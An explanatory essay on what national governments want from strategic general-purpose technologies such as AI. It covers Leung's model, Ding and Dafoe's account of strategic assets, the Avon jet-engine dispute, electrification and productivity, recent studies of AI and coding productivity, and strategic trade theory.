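# What National Governments Want from Strategic General-Purpose Technologies: Economic Gains, Military Value and Protection from Security Risks

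## What is a strategic general-purpose technology, and what do governments want from it?

A general-purpose technology is used across many sectors of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. The standard example is electricity, which lit streets, drove factory machines and pulled trams. Generators and motors grew better and cheaper for decades, and engineers in other industries used electric power for things its pioneers had not planned, from aluminium smelting to the computer. Economists have used the label since 1992, when Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described such technologies as possible "engines of growth".

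In an interview with the American think tank EIG (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding suggested a quick test for general-purpose technologies, which is to compare two technologies and ask which one transforms the other. He expects advances in AI to transform the electric-vehicle industry, but advances in electric vehicles are not transforming AI. By this test, AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and the steam engine, while the electric car is not.

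Some general-purpose technologies also matter a great deal to armed forces and intelligence agencies. Governments treat these differently from ordinary commercial technologies. They fund the early research, buy the products for their armed forces, and sometimes forbid their own companies to sell them abroad. Leung (2019) calls these strategic general-purpose technologies in her Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?* She defines them as general-purpose technologies with "the potential to deliver vast economic value and substantially affect national security", which makes them of central political interest to states, firms and researchers. She counts AI as an emerging example.

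### Leung's three tests

To meet the test of economic value, a technology must produce value that its developers can capture directly, because otherwise private firms have no reason to pursue it. Leung uses this condition to exclude things like transport infrastructure, which may raise a country's output in the long run but behaves like a public good in the short run. People cannot be kept from benefiting from it, and one person's use does not diminish another's, so markets supply too little of it.

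A technology can matter to security because it has military value or because it poses security risks, and either is enough to involve the state. It has military value if it could transform what an armed force can do. Aerospace technology, for example, extended war into the air and then into space, and satellites let the United States watch the Soviet Union during the Cold War. A technology poses security risks if its use could harm the public or the state, whether through malicious use, accidents, or what Leung calls structural risks, which arise from the situation that competing actors are in.

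General use, the remaining test, helps a technology meet the other two. Wide application produces the vast economic value. It also keeps researchers involved long after the first products reach the market, since each new application raises new problems. And it tends to make the technology dual-use, meaning usable for both civilian and military purposes. Leung applies "dual-use" to knowledge as well as to products. She notes that some writers use it more broadly, for anything that can do both good and harm, but the civilian-and-military sense is the one that explains the politics, because companies and defence ministries then have a stake in the same laboratories.

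Leung rated seven candidate technologies against these tests:

| Candidate | General use | Value to the economy | Relevance to security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biotechnology | High | High | High |
| Cryptography | High | High | High |
| Aerospace | Moderate | High | High |
| Nuclear technology | Low | High | High |
| Microprocessors | High | High | Low |
| Nanotechnology | High | Unclear | Unclear |
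| Lasers | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

Aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography scored highest overall and became her historical case studies. Nuclear technology does not qualify because it has few uses beyond power and weapons, though it is important in both. Nanotechnology does not qualify because its value and potential harms were still unknown. Lasers fall short on all three criteria, most clearly on security, while microprocessors fall short only on security.

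These ratings are one scholar's judgements, made without a stated threshold or measure, and at least one looks out of date. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China on national-security grounds, which is hard to reconcile with a rating of "Low". The chips arguably matter because of the AI that runs on them, but it is difficult to rate a general-purpose technology separately from the others that depend on it. Aerospace was included with only a "Moderate" rating for general use, so the boundary of the class is less clear than the definition suggests.

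### The three goals

In Leung's model the state, by which she means the national government, has three core goals.

It wants economic gains, to raise the nation's productivity and growth. It therefore supports the build-up of technological capability at home, so that the country can capture the rents of having its own firms at the frontier of a lucrative world market. (A rent is profit above what a firm needs to stay in business, and firms usually earn it because few rivals can match them.)

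Governments want to use strategic general-purpose technologies to strengthen their nations' defence and security capabilities. They do this partly by bringing commercial technology into the military technology base (the firms, laboratories, skills and equipment that armed forces draw on) and partly by increasing their own capacity to develop such technology.

A government also wants to reduce the security risks that the technology poses. Leung divides these risks into malicious use of the technology against the state and unintended harm, particularly from accidents and structural risks. She regards protection from unintended harm as a public good that citizens expect their government to provide.

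A country can achieve one half of the economic goal without the other. Productivity depends on how widely its businesses use a technology, wherever it was invented, while rents depend on where the leading firms are. A country that bought all its AI from abroad could in principle gain a great deal of productivity but earn almost no rents.

Leung is also slightly inconsistent in how she words the military goal. In her text, the state seeks to strengthen its capabilities, but her summary table lists the goal as "military leadership", which is stronger because only one state can lead at a time. The stronger wording suits the United States, since she deliberately chose cases in which the state was a leading technology power, and all of them are American.

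She built the model from existing scholarship and what she calls "general intuition", rather than from a survey of what governments say or spend, and then used the case studies to corroborate and refine it. The three goals are therefore best read as a reasonable starting assumption about governments, which may well be right but needs testing against cases that did not help to shape it.

### What firms and researchers control

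Governments acting alone rarely get what they want from these technologies, because others hold much of what is needed. Leung's model also includes firms and researchers. Firms want to maximise profit, and care about military value only so far as armed forces are customers. Researchers, whom she defines as those working in universities and non-profit institutions, want to pursue research out of some mixture of curiosity, prestige and hope of personal profit, and generally expect to do so openly.

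She then asks what each actor can use to shape the technology (a resource) and what limits its room for manoeuvre (a constraint):

| | State | Firms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Resource | Resource | Constraint |
| Capacity to innovate | Resource | Resource | Resource |
| Legislation | Resource | Constraint | Constraint |
| Public concern | Constraint | Constraint | Resource |

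The state's distinctive asset is its exclusive power to pass and change laws. Its weak point is innovation. Leung judged in 2019 that government had some capacity to innovate, as with DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds and incubates new technology, but was falling further behind firms and researchers. A government in that position has to buy what it needs, or persuade or compel others to provide it. Researchers depend on other people's money and accept its conditions, but they can often use public concern to their advantage because the public tends to see them as working for the common good.

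Firms and researchers are less distinct than they appear in the table. Leung observes elsewhere in the thesis that AI researchers are often employees of the firms. A researcher at a frontier firm (a company leading the technology's development) answers to an employer in a way that a professor does not.

### A rival account of "strategic"

Officials and lobbyists like the word "strategic" because it brings money and attention from the top of government, so they use it loosely. Ding and Dafoe (2020) tried to define it precisely in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*. Their account competes with Leung's but isn't entirely independent of it, because Allan Dafoe was one of her thesis examiners and she thanks him for helping to develop her definition.

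An asset is strategic, on their view, when it carries important rivalrous externalities that firms or military organisations will not handle well by themselves. An externality is a benefit or harm that falls on people other than those who decide, so that the deciders ignore it. It is rivalrous when one nation gains or loses by it relative to its competitors. Ding and Dafoe express the idea as a product:

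strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. "Nationalization" here means the degree to which the externality stays with one nation instead of spreading to everyone, not state ownership. Because the three terms are multiplied, a zero in any of them makes the result zero. So, unlike in ordinary speech, an asset can be important without being strategic. Ding and Dafoe give machine guns as an example, presumably because an army without them suffers directly and so has every reason to buy them without a push from the head of government.

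They describe three ways in which such externalities arise.

The cumulative logic applies to assets, such as aircraft engines, that take a long time to master, so an early lead tends to grow and newcomers struggle to enter. CSIS's *Powering Proliferation* notes that the skill of designing and making jet engines has built up over decades in the few countries that have it. A company deciding whether to invest in that skill, or to sell its results abroad, considers its own costs and revenue but not what the lead is worth to the nation.

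The infrastructure logic covers assets whose benefits spread through a whole economy or military system. A railway, for example, raises the value of farms, mines and factories along the line, and it can carry an army to the frontier. The company that lays the track collects only the fares and freight charges, so left to itself it will build too little.

The dependency logic covers supplies that a rival could cut off and that are hard to replace. One example is nitrates, the raw material for both fertiliser and explosives. Germany imported them from Chile before the First World War, and when the British blockade stopped the shipments, German chemists had to make up the shortfall by fixing nitrogen from the air. Each German importer had made a sensible purchase, but none had reason to consider what all the purchases together would mean in a war.

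Railways meet only one of the two definitions. Leung excludes transport infrastructure because its builders cannot capture enough of the value, while Ding and Dafoe call railways strategic for much the same reason. Leung is looking for technologies that private firms will race to develop, because these produce bargaining and conflict between firms and the state, whereas Ding and Dafoe are looking for cases where private decisions go wrong from the nation's point of view. AI plausibly meets both definitions, since its developers earn a great deal from it but capture only part of its value to everyone else.

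The published version of *The Logic of Strategic Assets* sets out when decision-makers *should* call an asset strategic, whereas Leung describes what governments want. A government can want something from a technology that firms would have delivered anyway, in which case it has no reason to step in under Ding and Dafoe's theory.

### The Avon engine

The first version of Ding and Dafoe's paper discusses a dispute between Britain and the United States in the early 1950s over a jet engine, the Rolls-Royce Avon. The case is also useful for Leung's account because two friendly governments ranked the three goals differently for the same engine.

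In May 1952 the British airline BOAC began the world's first commercial jet service with the de Havilland Comet. A second version, with the more efficient Avon engine, was to follow in 1954. American manufacturers were years behind. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the supply minister, Duncan Sandys, told Churchill that Britain's future as a great nation might depend to no small extent on seizing the opportunity. American officials objected. Engel (2000), in *We are not concerned who the buyer is*, explains that Soviet bombers lacked the Avon's axial-flow design. With it they might gain the range and power to reach the continental United States. If foreign airlines flew the Comet, Soviet agents could get at one in many airports.

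The Americans could point to a precedent. In 1946 Clement Attlee's government agreed to sell the Soviet Union two older Rolls-Royce engines, the Nene and the Derwent, despite the foreign secretary's misgivings. Rolls-Royce was confident that it could stay well ahead of any buyer. Soviet engineers copied the Nene and put it in the MiG-15, the fighter that outclassed most American aircraft over Korea. FlightGlobal reported that a British minister later told Parliament that 35 Nenes and 30 Derwents had gone to Russia between 1946 and 1948, and that the sale had cut Britain's 1946 lead of some five years by about two years. In this example of the cumulative logic, Rolls-Royce set the price of the engines, but other people, including American pilots, bore the harm from the reduced lead.

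Under Churchill, a cabinet committee weighed the danger against the country's need for foreign currency and drew up safeguards. No aircraft with the engine could fly to or over Communist territory. British technicians would do all scheduled maintenance on British soil for the first 18 months of an engine's service. Spare engines would travel abroad only in British ships, and any kept in a foreign country would stay in buildings that the British owned and supervised. Officials also considered chaining the spares to the floor and giving the embassy the key, but decided that this went too far.

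The Americans were not satisfied, because they did not want their security to depend on how carefully commercial airlines guarded their engines. This is an example of the externality problem, since the harm from an airline's carelessness would fall on others. The Americans also argued that a 1949 agreement gave them a say over technology developed partly with American help. But their motives were mixed. The American diplomat in charge of the negotiations admitted to the British ambassador that his team was under pressure from the American aircraft industry, which stood to gain time to catch up. The British pointed out that the Pentagon was planning to sell fighters with similar engines to European air forces, and one British analyst thought that giving such engines to the Italians would be riskier than landing a Comet in Red Square.

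The dispute ran for nearly two years, and London decided in 1954 to go ahead with the exports. Events soon made that decision less important. Comets broke up in flight, the Air Ministry grounded the fleet, and Britain lost its lead over its American competitors during the years of repair work. At the 1954 May Day parade in Moscow, the Soviet air force flew new bombers whose axial-flow engines looked more powerful than the Avon. The Soviets had built these engines without British or American ones to copy.

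That last fact weakens the American position, at least in hindsight, because blocking exports of the Avon would not have kept this kind of engine out of Soviet bombers. The earlier sale of the Nene is still open to criticism, since it seems to have saved Soviet engineers a couple of years. The value of withholding a technology depends on how soon the rival would have had an equivalent anyway, and in 1952 neither government knew that.

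### Whose security risk?

The Avon dispute also shows a difficulty with Leung's third goal, protection from security risks. She includes hostile states among those who might use a technology maliciously, alongside terrorists, criminals and rogue individuals. But a state that arms itself with a new technology is pursuing her second goal, military value. The military value that Moscow gained from a bomber with better engines was a security risk to Washington.

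Leung addresses the problem in a footnote, where she writes that "malicious" is "a matter of perception". She adds that state A may see state B as malicious merely because B is strengthening its forces, including defensive ones. From B's point of view, it is pursuing military usefulness as states ordinarily do.

Governments cannot all advance the military goal and this part of the risk goal at once, because one state's military gains make its rival less secure. The rival may respond with a military programme of its own, which then becomes a risk to the first state. Leung said on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019) that this kind of competition leads actors to take larger risks than they otherwise would, so the rival's response can also make accidents more likely in its own country.

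Counting a competitor's progress as a risk also makes the label easy to abuse, because almost any restriction on trade with that competitor can then be presented as protection, even if it mainly helps domestic manufacturers. The American negotiators in the Comet affair may have been sincerely worried about Soviet bombers while also helping Boeing.

Accidents are different, since everyone regards an unintended failure as a harm. They can also get less attention than the enemy does. While British and American officials argued over guards, ships and locked buildings, metal fatigue in the Comet's pressurised cabin caused three aircraft to explode in the air, killing 99 people.

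## How does a general-purpose technology raise national productivity?

Productivity is the amount a country produces relative to the inputs it uses. Official statistics usually give labour productivity, which is output per hour of work. Economic historians often prefer total factor productivity, which compares output with labour and capital together. Any new technology can raise both a little by doing an old job more cheaply, as when a factory replaces its steam engine with an electric motor and spends less on fuel. Much of the gain from a general-purpose technology tends to come from the inventions it prompts in other industries.

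### Inventors who depend on each other

Research in a user industry becomes more productive when the general-purpose technology improves. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg called this effect "innovational complementarities". *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) quotes their definition.

Suppose a company brings out a smaller, cheaper electric motor. A toolmaker now has a reason to design a lathe with a built-in motor. As factories buy the lathe, motor sales rise. The larger market makes it worthwhile for the motor company to fund the next improvement, which makes further inventions profitable in industries that had held back. This cycle can continue for decades.

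A general-purpose technology and the products that use it tend to improve too slowly, because the companies developing each ignore what the others gain. In an invented example, a better motor would cost $10 million to develop and would bring the motor company $8 million in extra profit and the toolmakers $6 million. The country would gain $14 million for $10 million, but the motor company would lose $2 million, so it leaves the motor as it is. A new range of lathes would cost the toolmakers $10 million, earn them $8 million and bring the motor company $6 million. The toolmakers would also lose $2 million, so they don't go ahead either, although the two projects together would leave the country $8 million better off. In practice, each project would probably be worth more if the other went ahead, which gives both sides a further reason to wait.

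The companies could try to strike a deal, but it is hard to write a contract about inventions that nobody has thought of yet. If the motor company charges more, it discourages the toolmakers from inventing. There are also usually many user industries. When toolmakers buy more motors, they help pay for improvements that also benefit printers and bakers, but they have no reason to take that benefit into account.

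This gives a government a reason to intervene, but the effect also crosses borders. An American motor can lead a Belgian firm to design a new lathe, so a government that pays for better motors partly subsidises foreign toolmakers. If it instead helps its own factories adopt the motor, it keeps more of the gain at home, wherever the motor came from.

### Why the gain arrives late

Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but for decades electricity made little visible difference to the productivity of American factories. According to David and Wright, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

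A steam-powered factory typically had a large engine that turned long overhead shafts, with belts running down to the machines. Many of the first owners to electrify kept the shafts and belts. Under "group drive", an electric motor turned a section of shafting, which drove a group of machines. The owner saved some energy, but the building still needed walls strong enough to hold up the shafts, and the machines still stood where the shafts could reach them.

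The larger savings came with "unit drive", in which each machine has its own motor. Builders could leave out the shafts and put up lighter, single-storey factories. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials moved through faster. They could also alter one department without stopping the rest. But these benefits rarely justified replacing a serviceable steam-age plant. Many firms built new plants only in the 1920s, when investment was high and power from regional utilities had become much cheaper. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929.

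Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries in that decade, which suggests a common cause. David and Wright think there were two, electrification and higher wages. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. This suited electrified plants, which needed reliable workers because they were easy to disrupt.

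Some of the delay may also come from how productivity is measured. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) points out that a general-purpose technology needs a lot of investment in things like skills and reorganisation, which national accounts measure badly or not at all. For example, a firm's 100 workers might make 100 units a year. If ten of them spend a year working out a better method instead, output falls to 90 units and measured productivity falls by 10%. The next year, all 100 workers use the new method and make 110 units, so measured productivity rises by 22%. If statisticians had counted the new method as part of the first year's output, they would have recorded no fall that year and a 10% rise the next.

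Measured growth is thus too low at first and too high later, forming a J-shaped curve. When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors adjusted the US figures for hidden investment connected with research, software and computer hardware, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level. They found the equivalent effect for AI was still small in 2018 but growing.

The story of the factories and the J-curve offer two possible reasons for disappointing productivity statistics in the early years of a technology. Factories with group drive were less productive than they could have been, whereas firms at the bottom of the J-curve are making something useful that the statistics don't count.

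There is no standard delay between a general-purpose technology's arrival and its productivity gains that could be used to predict the next delay. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) found that Americans adopted electricity more broadly than information technology, and that the productivity slowdown was stronger in the computer era.

### A rough formula

A simple way to estimate what a technology will do for productivity is to multiply three numbers:

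productivity gain ≈ share of costs affected × share adopted × cost saving

The productivity gain from a general-purpose technology can be estimated by multiplying three numbers: the share of the economy's costs spent on work the technology could do or improve, the share of that work for which firms actually use it, and the percentage by which it cuts costs when they do. In a hypothetical example, if AI could affect 20% of costs, firms adopted it for a quarter of that work, and it cut costs there by 30%, the gain would be 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.015, or 1.5%. This is a one-time rise in the level of productivity. If it took ten years to arrive, it would add about 0.15 percentage points to growth each year.

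Because the formula multiplies its terms, doubling adoption from 25% to 50% raises productivity as much as doubling the cost saving from 30% to 60%. Doubling adoption only requires more people to use the existing technology, while doubling the cost saving would require a much better one.

Much of the disagreement among economists about AI is over which numbers to use in this formula. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu used cautious ones and got a gain of about 0.7% in total over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same approach with a wider range of published inputs and got a middle estimate of about 0.7 percentage points every year, roughly ten times as much. Both estimates relied on studies of early tools. AI agents can now do far more of the work, so the share of costs affected and the saving are presumably higher than either estimate assumed, though the agents' greater ability is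 only weak evidence of how widely they will be used.

The formula also leaves out complementary invention. If energy made up 5% of a factory's costs around 1900, and every factory adopted electricity and cut its energy bill by 30%, the formula would again give 1.5%. But total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by about 76% over the 1920s, according to estimates that David and Wright cite. Even if electricity caused only a modest part of that growth, a calculation based only on energy bills would have missed nearly all of electricity's contribution.

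### Does a country need to lead, or only to adopt?

Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) takes the case for adoption furthest. According to Wellisz's summary in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), it argues that nations rise by spreading general-purpose technologies across many industries rather than by dominating a few "leading" ones. Ding told the think tank ECIPE (2025) that he had studied earlier industrial revolutions for lessons about AI and found that the evidence pointed away from the usual account. He focuses on domestic productivity rather than rents earned abroad.

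Ding's explanation rests on "skill infrastructure", the education and training that give a broad base of ordinary engineers the knowledge to apply a technology. In the First Industrial Revolution, Britain's large class of mechanics and engineers, some of whom learned from night lectures at mechanics' institutes, spread machinery from one trade to another. In the Second, the United States pulled ahead of Germany, which had the celebrated chemists, by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its industries. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, although many people had expected it to. Ding attributes this to the wider spread of computers through the American economy, particularly in services. He also tests, across a larger group of countries, whether software-engineering skills are linked to the spread of computers.

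Japan is the most telling case, because it led in the industries that were supposed to matter and still didn't overtake. It is also the case that one reviewer attacks in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews with a reply from Ding. David Kang argues that Japan had too few people to match the American economy, however well it used computers. Ding replies that he is explaining differences in productivity as well as size, and that Japan came close on both counts. In the early 1990s its output per head peaked at about 85% of the American level, and its total output reached 71%. (China's total is now about 65%.)

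That seems a fair answer on population, but Kang's other explanation is harder to dismiss. Japan's economy grew by less than 1% a year between 1990 and 2019, which he blames on a complacent political system that put off reforms. If he is right, the slow spread of computers may have been one symptom of a wider problem rather than the cause of Japan's failure to catch up.

Daniel Drezner objects that Ding's theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can tell beforehand which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding points to methods that use patents, such as counting how many classes of technology mention a given technology, but he admits that no forecast is perfect. Drezner also objects that Ding's book leaves out politics. Diffusion creates losers as well as winners, and its benefits take decades to arrive, longer than most politicians can wait.

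Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen would like Ding's theory to specify in advance which institutions produce good diffusion. This may be the theory's most serious gap, since people who accept the theory can draw opposite conclusions from it. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI because of its software engineers and how much its businesses already use information technology. *Beyond the Frontier* (Curtis, 2026) starts from Ding's argument but concludes that China is pulling ahead, because it plans and builds infrastructure over decades. Three industrial revolutions are too few to settle whether engineers or infrastructure matter more.

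### Has AI raised productivity yet?

Productivity in the United States is growing reasonably fast, but AI's effect is hard to see in the national figures. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming and government rose by 2.4% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019. That is well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, but almost the same as the 2.2% average since 1947. For much of the period since 2019, AI also could not do very much.

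In the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest in six years. The first estimate was only 3.6%, so one quarter's figure should be read with caution. BLS also revised the figure for the whole year by 0.3 points from the 2.1% it reported in November in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That revision is twice the yearly gain in the worked example above, so an effect of that size from AI could go undetected.

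Studies of programmers give a clearer view, since programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double their output within a year, as measured by pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The average active developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, meeting his target.

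Not all of this was due to AI. To isolate its effect, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The study was not a randomised experiment, and two alternative statistical methods gave gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither firmly established. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending. Over nine months, its monthly bill for one of its two main tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer, which matters because productivity depends on costs as well as output.

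Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, a gain that could have been chance. The newer repositories also used more modern programming technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, the pattern looks much like the trouble factory owners had fitting electric motors into buildings designed for steam.

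More code changes do not necessarily mean more useful software. Mert Demirer, an economist at MIT, told MIT Sloan that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. But *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that most of the gain disappeared before the software was released. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every type of tool, including agents that work unsupervised, made 180% more code changes, worked on 50% more projects and released 30% more software.

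Demirer and his co-authors blame the steps that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two have equal weight, an assumption made here only for illustration, output at one stage is

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

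where both inputs start at 1. Doubling the amount of code raises output by about 21%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. Larger gains have to come from the human side, or from handing more of the human work to AI.

The company that He and colleagues studied handed over some of that work. Pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Developers had to undo changes no more often than before, which is encouraging, though this is a crude measure of quality.

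Even released software may do little for productivity if nobody uses it. Demirer and his colleagues found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may need longer to find them. Both studies stop in the first half of 2026, and better models may have eased some of these bottlenecks since then. Programming is also much further along than other uses of AI, so the numbers may not apply to other work.

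### How governments encourage adoption

The obvious policy under Ding's theory is to train people. In his reply in Drezner and colleagues' roundtable, he approves of the workforce programmes in the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, provided the government fully implements them. He also thinks the United States should remain open to Chinese students, who add to its supply of AI engineers. He concedes that it is hard to win support for diffusion policies, because their benefits are spread thinly over many people. Policies that favour a leading industry benefit a smaller group, who presumably have more reason to lobby for them.

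Other policies aim at infrastructure. Curtis cites rural electrification and the interstate highways as American successes, and proposes a public fund that might quickly unlock an initial trillion dollars for projects such as power grids and data centres. His main foreign example is China's Belt and Road Initiative, which finances ports, railways and digital networks in other countries. He admits that its record is mixed, and he doesn't measure how much it has sped up the adoption of any technology. The electrification of American factories is better evidence that public rules can help. Political changes let utilities escape regulation by individual towns and build large regional networks, which David and Wright give as one reason power became cheaper. They don't estimate how much later factories would have electrified without those changes.

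Governments also pay firms to adopt new technology. In 2022 Britain offered small businesses up to £5,000 off approved software, but closed the scheme the following year because too few of them applied. A discount on software doesn't cover the often larger cost of reorganising a business around it.

China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A study by He and colleagues covered only one company, but its results give reason to doubt that such targets will do much by themselves. Output barely changed when the company's chief technology officer announced his goal, but rose as individual developers gained experience with the tools. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users, who would still count towards an adoption target, gained nothing.

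## Can a government capture the profits of frontier firms for the nation?

Unlike productivity gains, rents depend on having leading firms at home. In the early 1980s the economists Barbara Spencer and James Brander worked out how a government might win rents for its own country at another's expense. Economists call their theory strategic trade policy. *Strategic Trade Policy* (Spencer and Brander, 2008) explains that "strategic" refers here to markets with so few sellers that each has to anticipate what the others will do, not to military aims or an industry's importance.

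### Boeing, Airbus and a subsidy of 10

Krugman (1987), in *Is Free Trade Passé?*, gives a well-known example with made-up numbers. Boeing and Airbus are each deciding whether to build a 150-seat airliner, and the market has room for only one. All the customers are outside America and Europe, so America's gain is just Boeing's profit, and Europe's gain is Airbus's profit minus any subsidy.

| | Airbus builds | Airbus stays out |
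|---|---|---|
| Boeing builds | Boeing −5, Airbus −5 | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 |
| Boeing stays out | Boeing 0, Airbus 100 | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 |

Boeing has a head start, so it commits first. Airbus would then lose 5 if it entered and earn nothing if it stayed out, so it stays out and Boeing earns 100.

Now suppose that, before Boeing commits itself, European governments promise Airbus 10 if it builds the aircraft, whatever Boeing does. Airbus would earn 5 in a shared market and 110 alone, so it will build in either case. Boeing knows this and would lose 5 by building too, so it stays out, and Airbus earns 110. After paying the subsidy, Europe is 100 better off, the same amount that America has lost.

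The promised subsidy deters Boeing only if Boeing believes the Europeans will still pay it after Boeing has started building. If Boeing expected them to back down, it would build anyway.

These numbers favor the subsidy because Europe would gain 100 if Boeing stayed out and lose only 5 if Boeing built anyway. On average, the policy pays off if it has even a 5% chance of driving Boeing out. If the market were worth 10 instead of 100, that chance would have to be better than one in three.

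### How the gain can vanish

Krugman doubts that any government would know the numbers in the table. Suppose Boeing's costs are lower than the Europeans think, so that it would earn 5 in a shared market instead of losing 5. Boeing then builds whether or not Airbus does. With the subsidy, Airbus builds too and makes 5. But European governments have paid 10, so Europe is 5 worse off than if they had done nothing.

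Washington could also retaliate. If it promises Boeing a subsidy of 10 as well, both firms build and earn 5 after the subsidy, but each side loses 5 overall once the cost of the subsidy is counted. In this example, Washington would do better not to match the European subsidy once that promise is firm, because it would break even instead of losing 5.

That changes when the market can support both firms. In an example from Spencer and Brander, Boeing and Airbus each earn 25 without subsidies. If only one government subsidises exports, its country gets 35 and the other gets 5. If both do, each country gets 10. Each government does better by subsidising, whatever the other does, so both subsidise and each country gets less than half of what it would have had without subsidies. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it helps explain why governments sign trade agreements that restrict subsidies.

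A third manufacturer, subsidized by its own government, could enter after Boeing has left. Airbus would again be sharing the market, and Europe would be back to a loss of 5. Krugman quotes the economist Avinash Dixit's question about markets with room for four or five firms, "Where's the rent?" In those markets, new firms enter even without a subsidy until the unusual profits are gone, and foreign customers receive the benefit of any subsidy as lower prices.

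Even a successful subsidy harms other parts of the economy. A subsidized Airbus would hire engineers away from other European exporters and bid up engineers' pay, which would weaken those exporters against their foreign rivals. So a government needs to understand the rest of the economy as well as the industry it wants to help. It also has to resist lobbying by the firms that would benefit. Krugman concluded that free trade was no longer always the best policy in economic theory, but that it was still a reasonable rule of thumb.

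### Where the extra profit comes from

A subsidy can pay even if the rival stays in the market. Brander and Spencer, in *Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry*, showed that this is possible when a firm's price is above the cost of making one more unit. An invented case shows how it works. Two firms, one at home and one abroad, each choose how many units to export to a third country. Their profit on each unit is

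margin = $12 − $1 × (home firm's units + foreign firm's units)

Without a subsidy, each firm sells 4 units at a margin of $4 and earns $16. If the home government pays its firm $3 for every unit exported, the home firm does best by selling 6 units. The foreign firm faces a lower price and cuts back to 3. The margin falls to $3, so the home firm earns $18 from its customers and another $18 from the government, while the foreign firm's profit drops from $16 to $9. The subsidy is a transfer within the home country, so the country gains $2, the increase in what the firm earns from customers.

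Without the subsidy, the home firm could have announced that it would sell 6 units, but its rival would not have believed it, because the firm would have wanted to sell fewer.

The government in this example spends $18 to make the country $2 richer, and no other subsidy would do better. If raising that $18 in taxes does more than $2 of damage to the economy, by discouraging work or investment, the country loses. Spencer and Brander accept that the cost of raising taxes weakens the case for subsidies.

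The result also depends on how firms compete. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman showed in 1986 that if two such firms set prices rather than quantities, the best policy is usually to tax exports, not subsidise them. The tax leads the home firm to charge more, and its rival raises its price in response. The home country's combined profit and tax revenue then rise, even though its firm sells less. AI companies do some of both, since they commit to data-centre capacity years ahead and then compete on price. The theory therefore doesn't show clearly whether a government should subsidise or tax them.

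### Why an early lead may last

Rents tend to last longer in industries with large fixed costs. A new chip factory costs about $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024), and a newcomer with few customers has little chance of recovering that.

Learning by doing, the fall in costs that comes with experience, also protects the leader. *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft* (Baldwin and Krugman, 1988) reproduces an American government estimate for a 150-seat airliner. Over the first ten aircraft, the cost of each one falls by about 29% each time total output doubles. After the fiftieth, it still falls by about 19% per doubling.

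Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) estimate a learning rate of around 22% for chips in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*. A learning rate usually means the percentage fall in unit cost each time cumulative output doubles. If it does here, a manufacturer that has made eight times as many chips as a newcomer has less than half the newcomer's unit costs.

That calculation assumes that newcomers learn only from their own production, but Goldberg and colleagues found that experience in one country substantially lowered costs in others. They suspect that knowledge spreads through customers and equipment suppliers who work with manufacturers in several countries. This spread of knowledge erodes the leader's rent, but it depends on firms being willing to share. They found no country other than the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology.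 They think China has struggled to reach the frontier, despite having policies much like its neighbours', because it had less access to foreign technology.

Frontier AI also has large fixed costs, but rivals have caught up quickly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that was roughly competitive with OpenAI's and far more efficient, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), a critical essay on American AI policy. Investors had apparently expected frontier AI to stay scarce, and the market value of Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips, fell by almost $600 billion before recovering.

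### What the Airbus subsidy achieved

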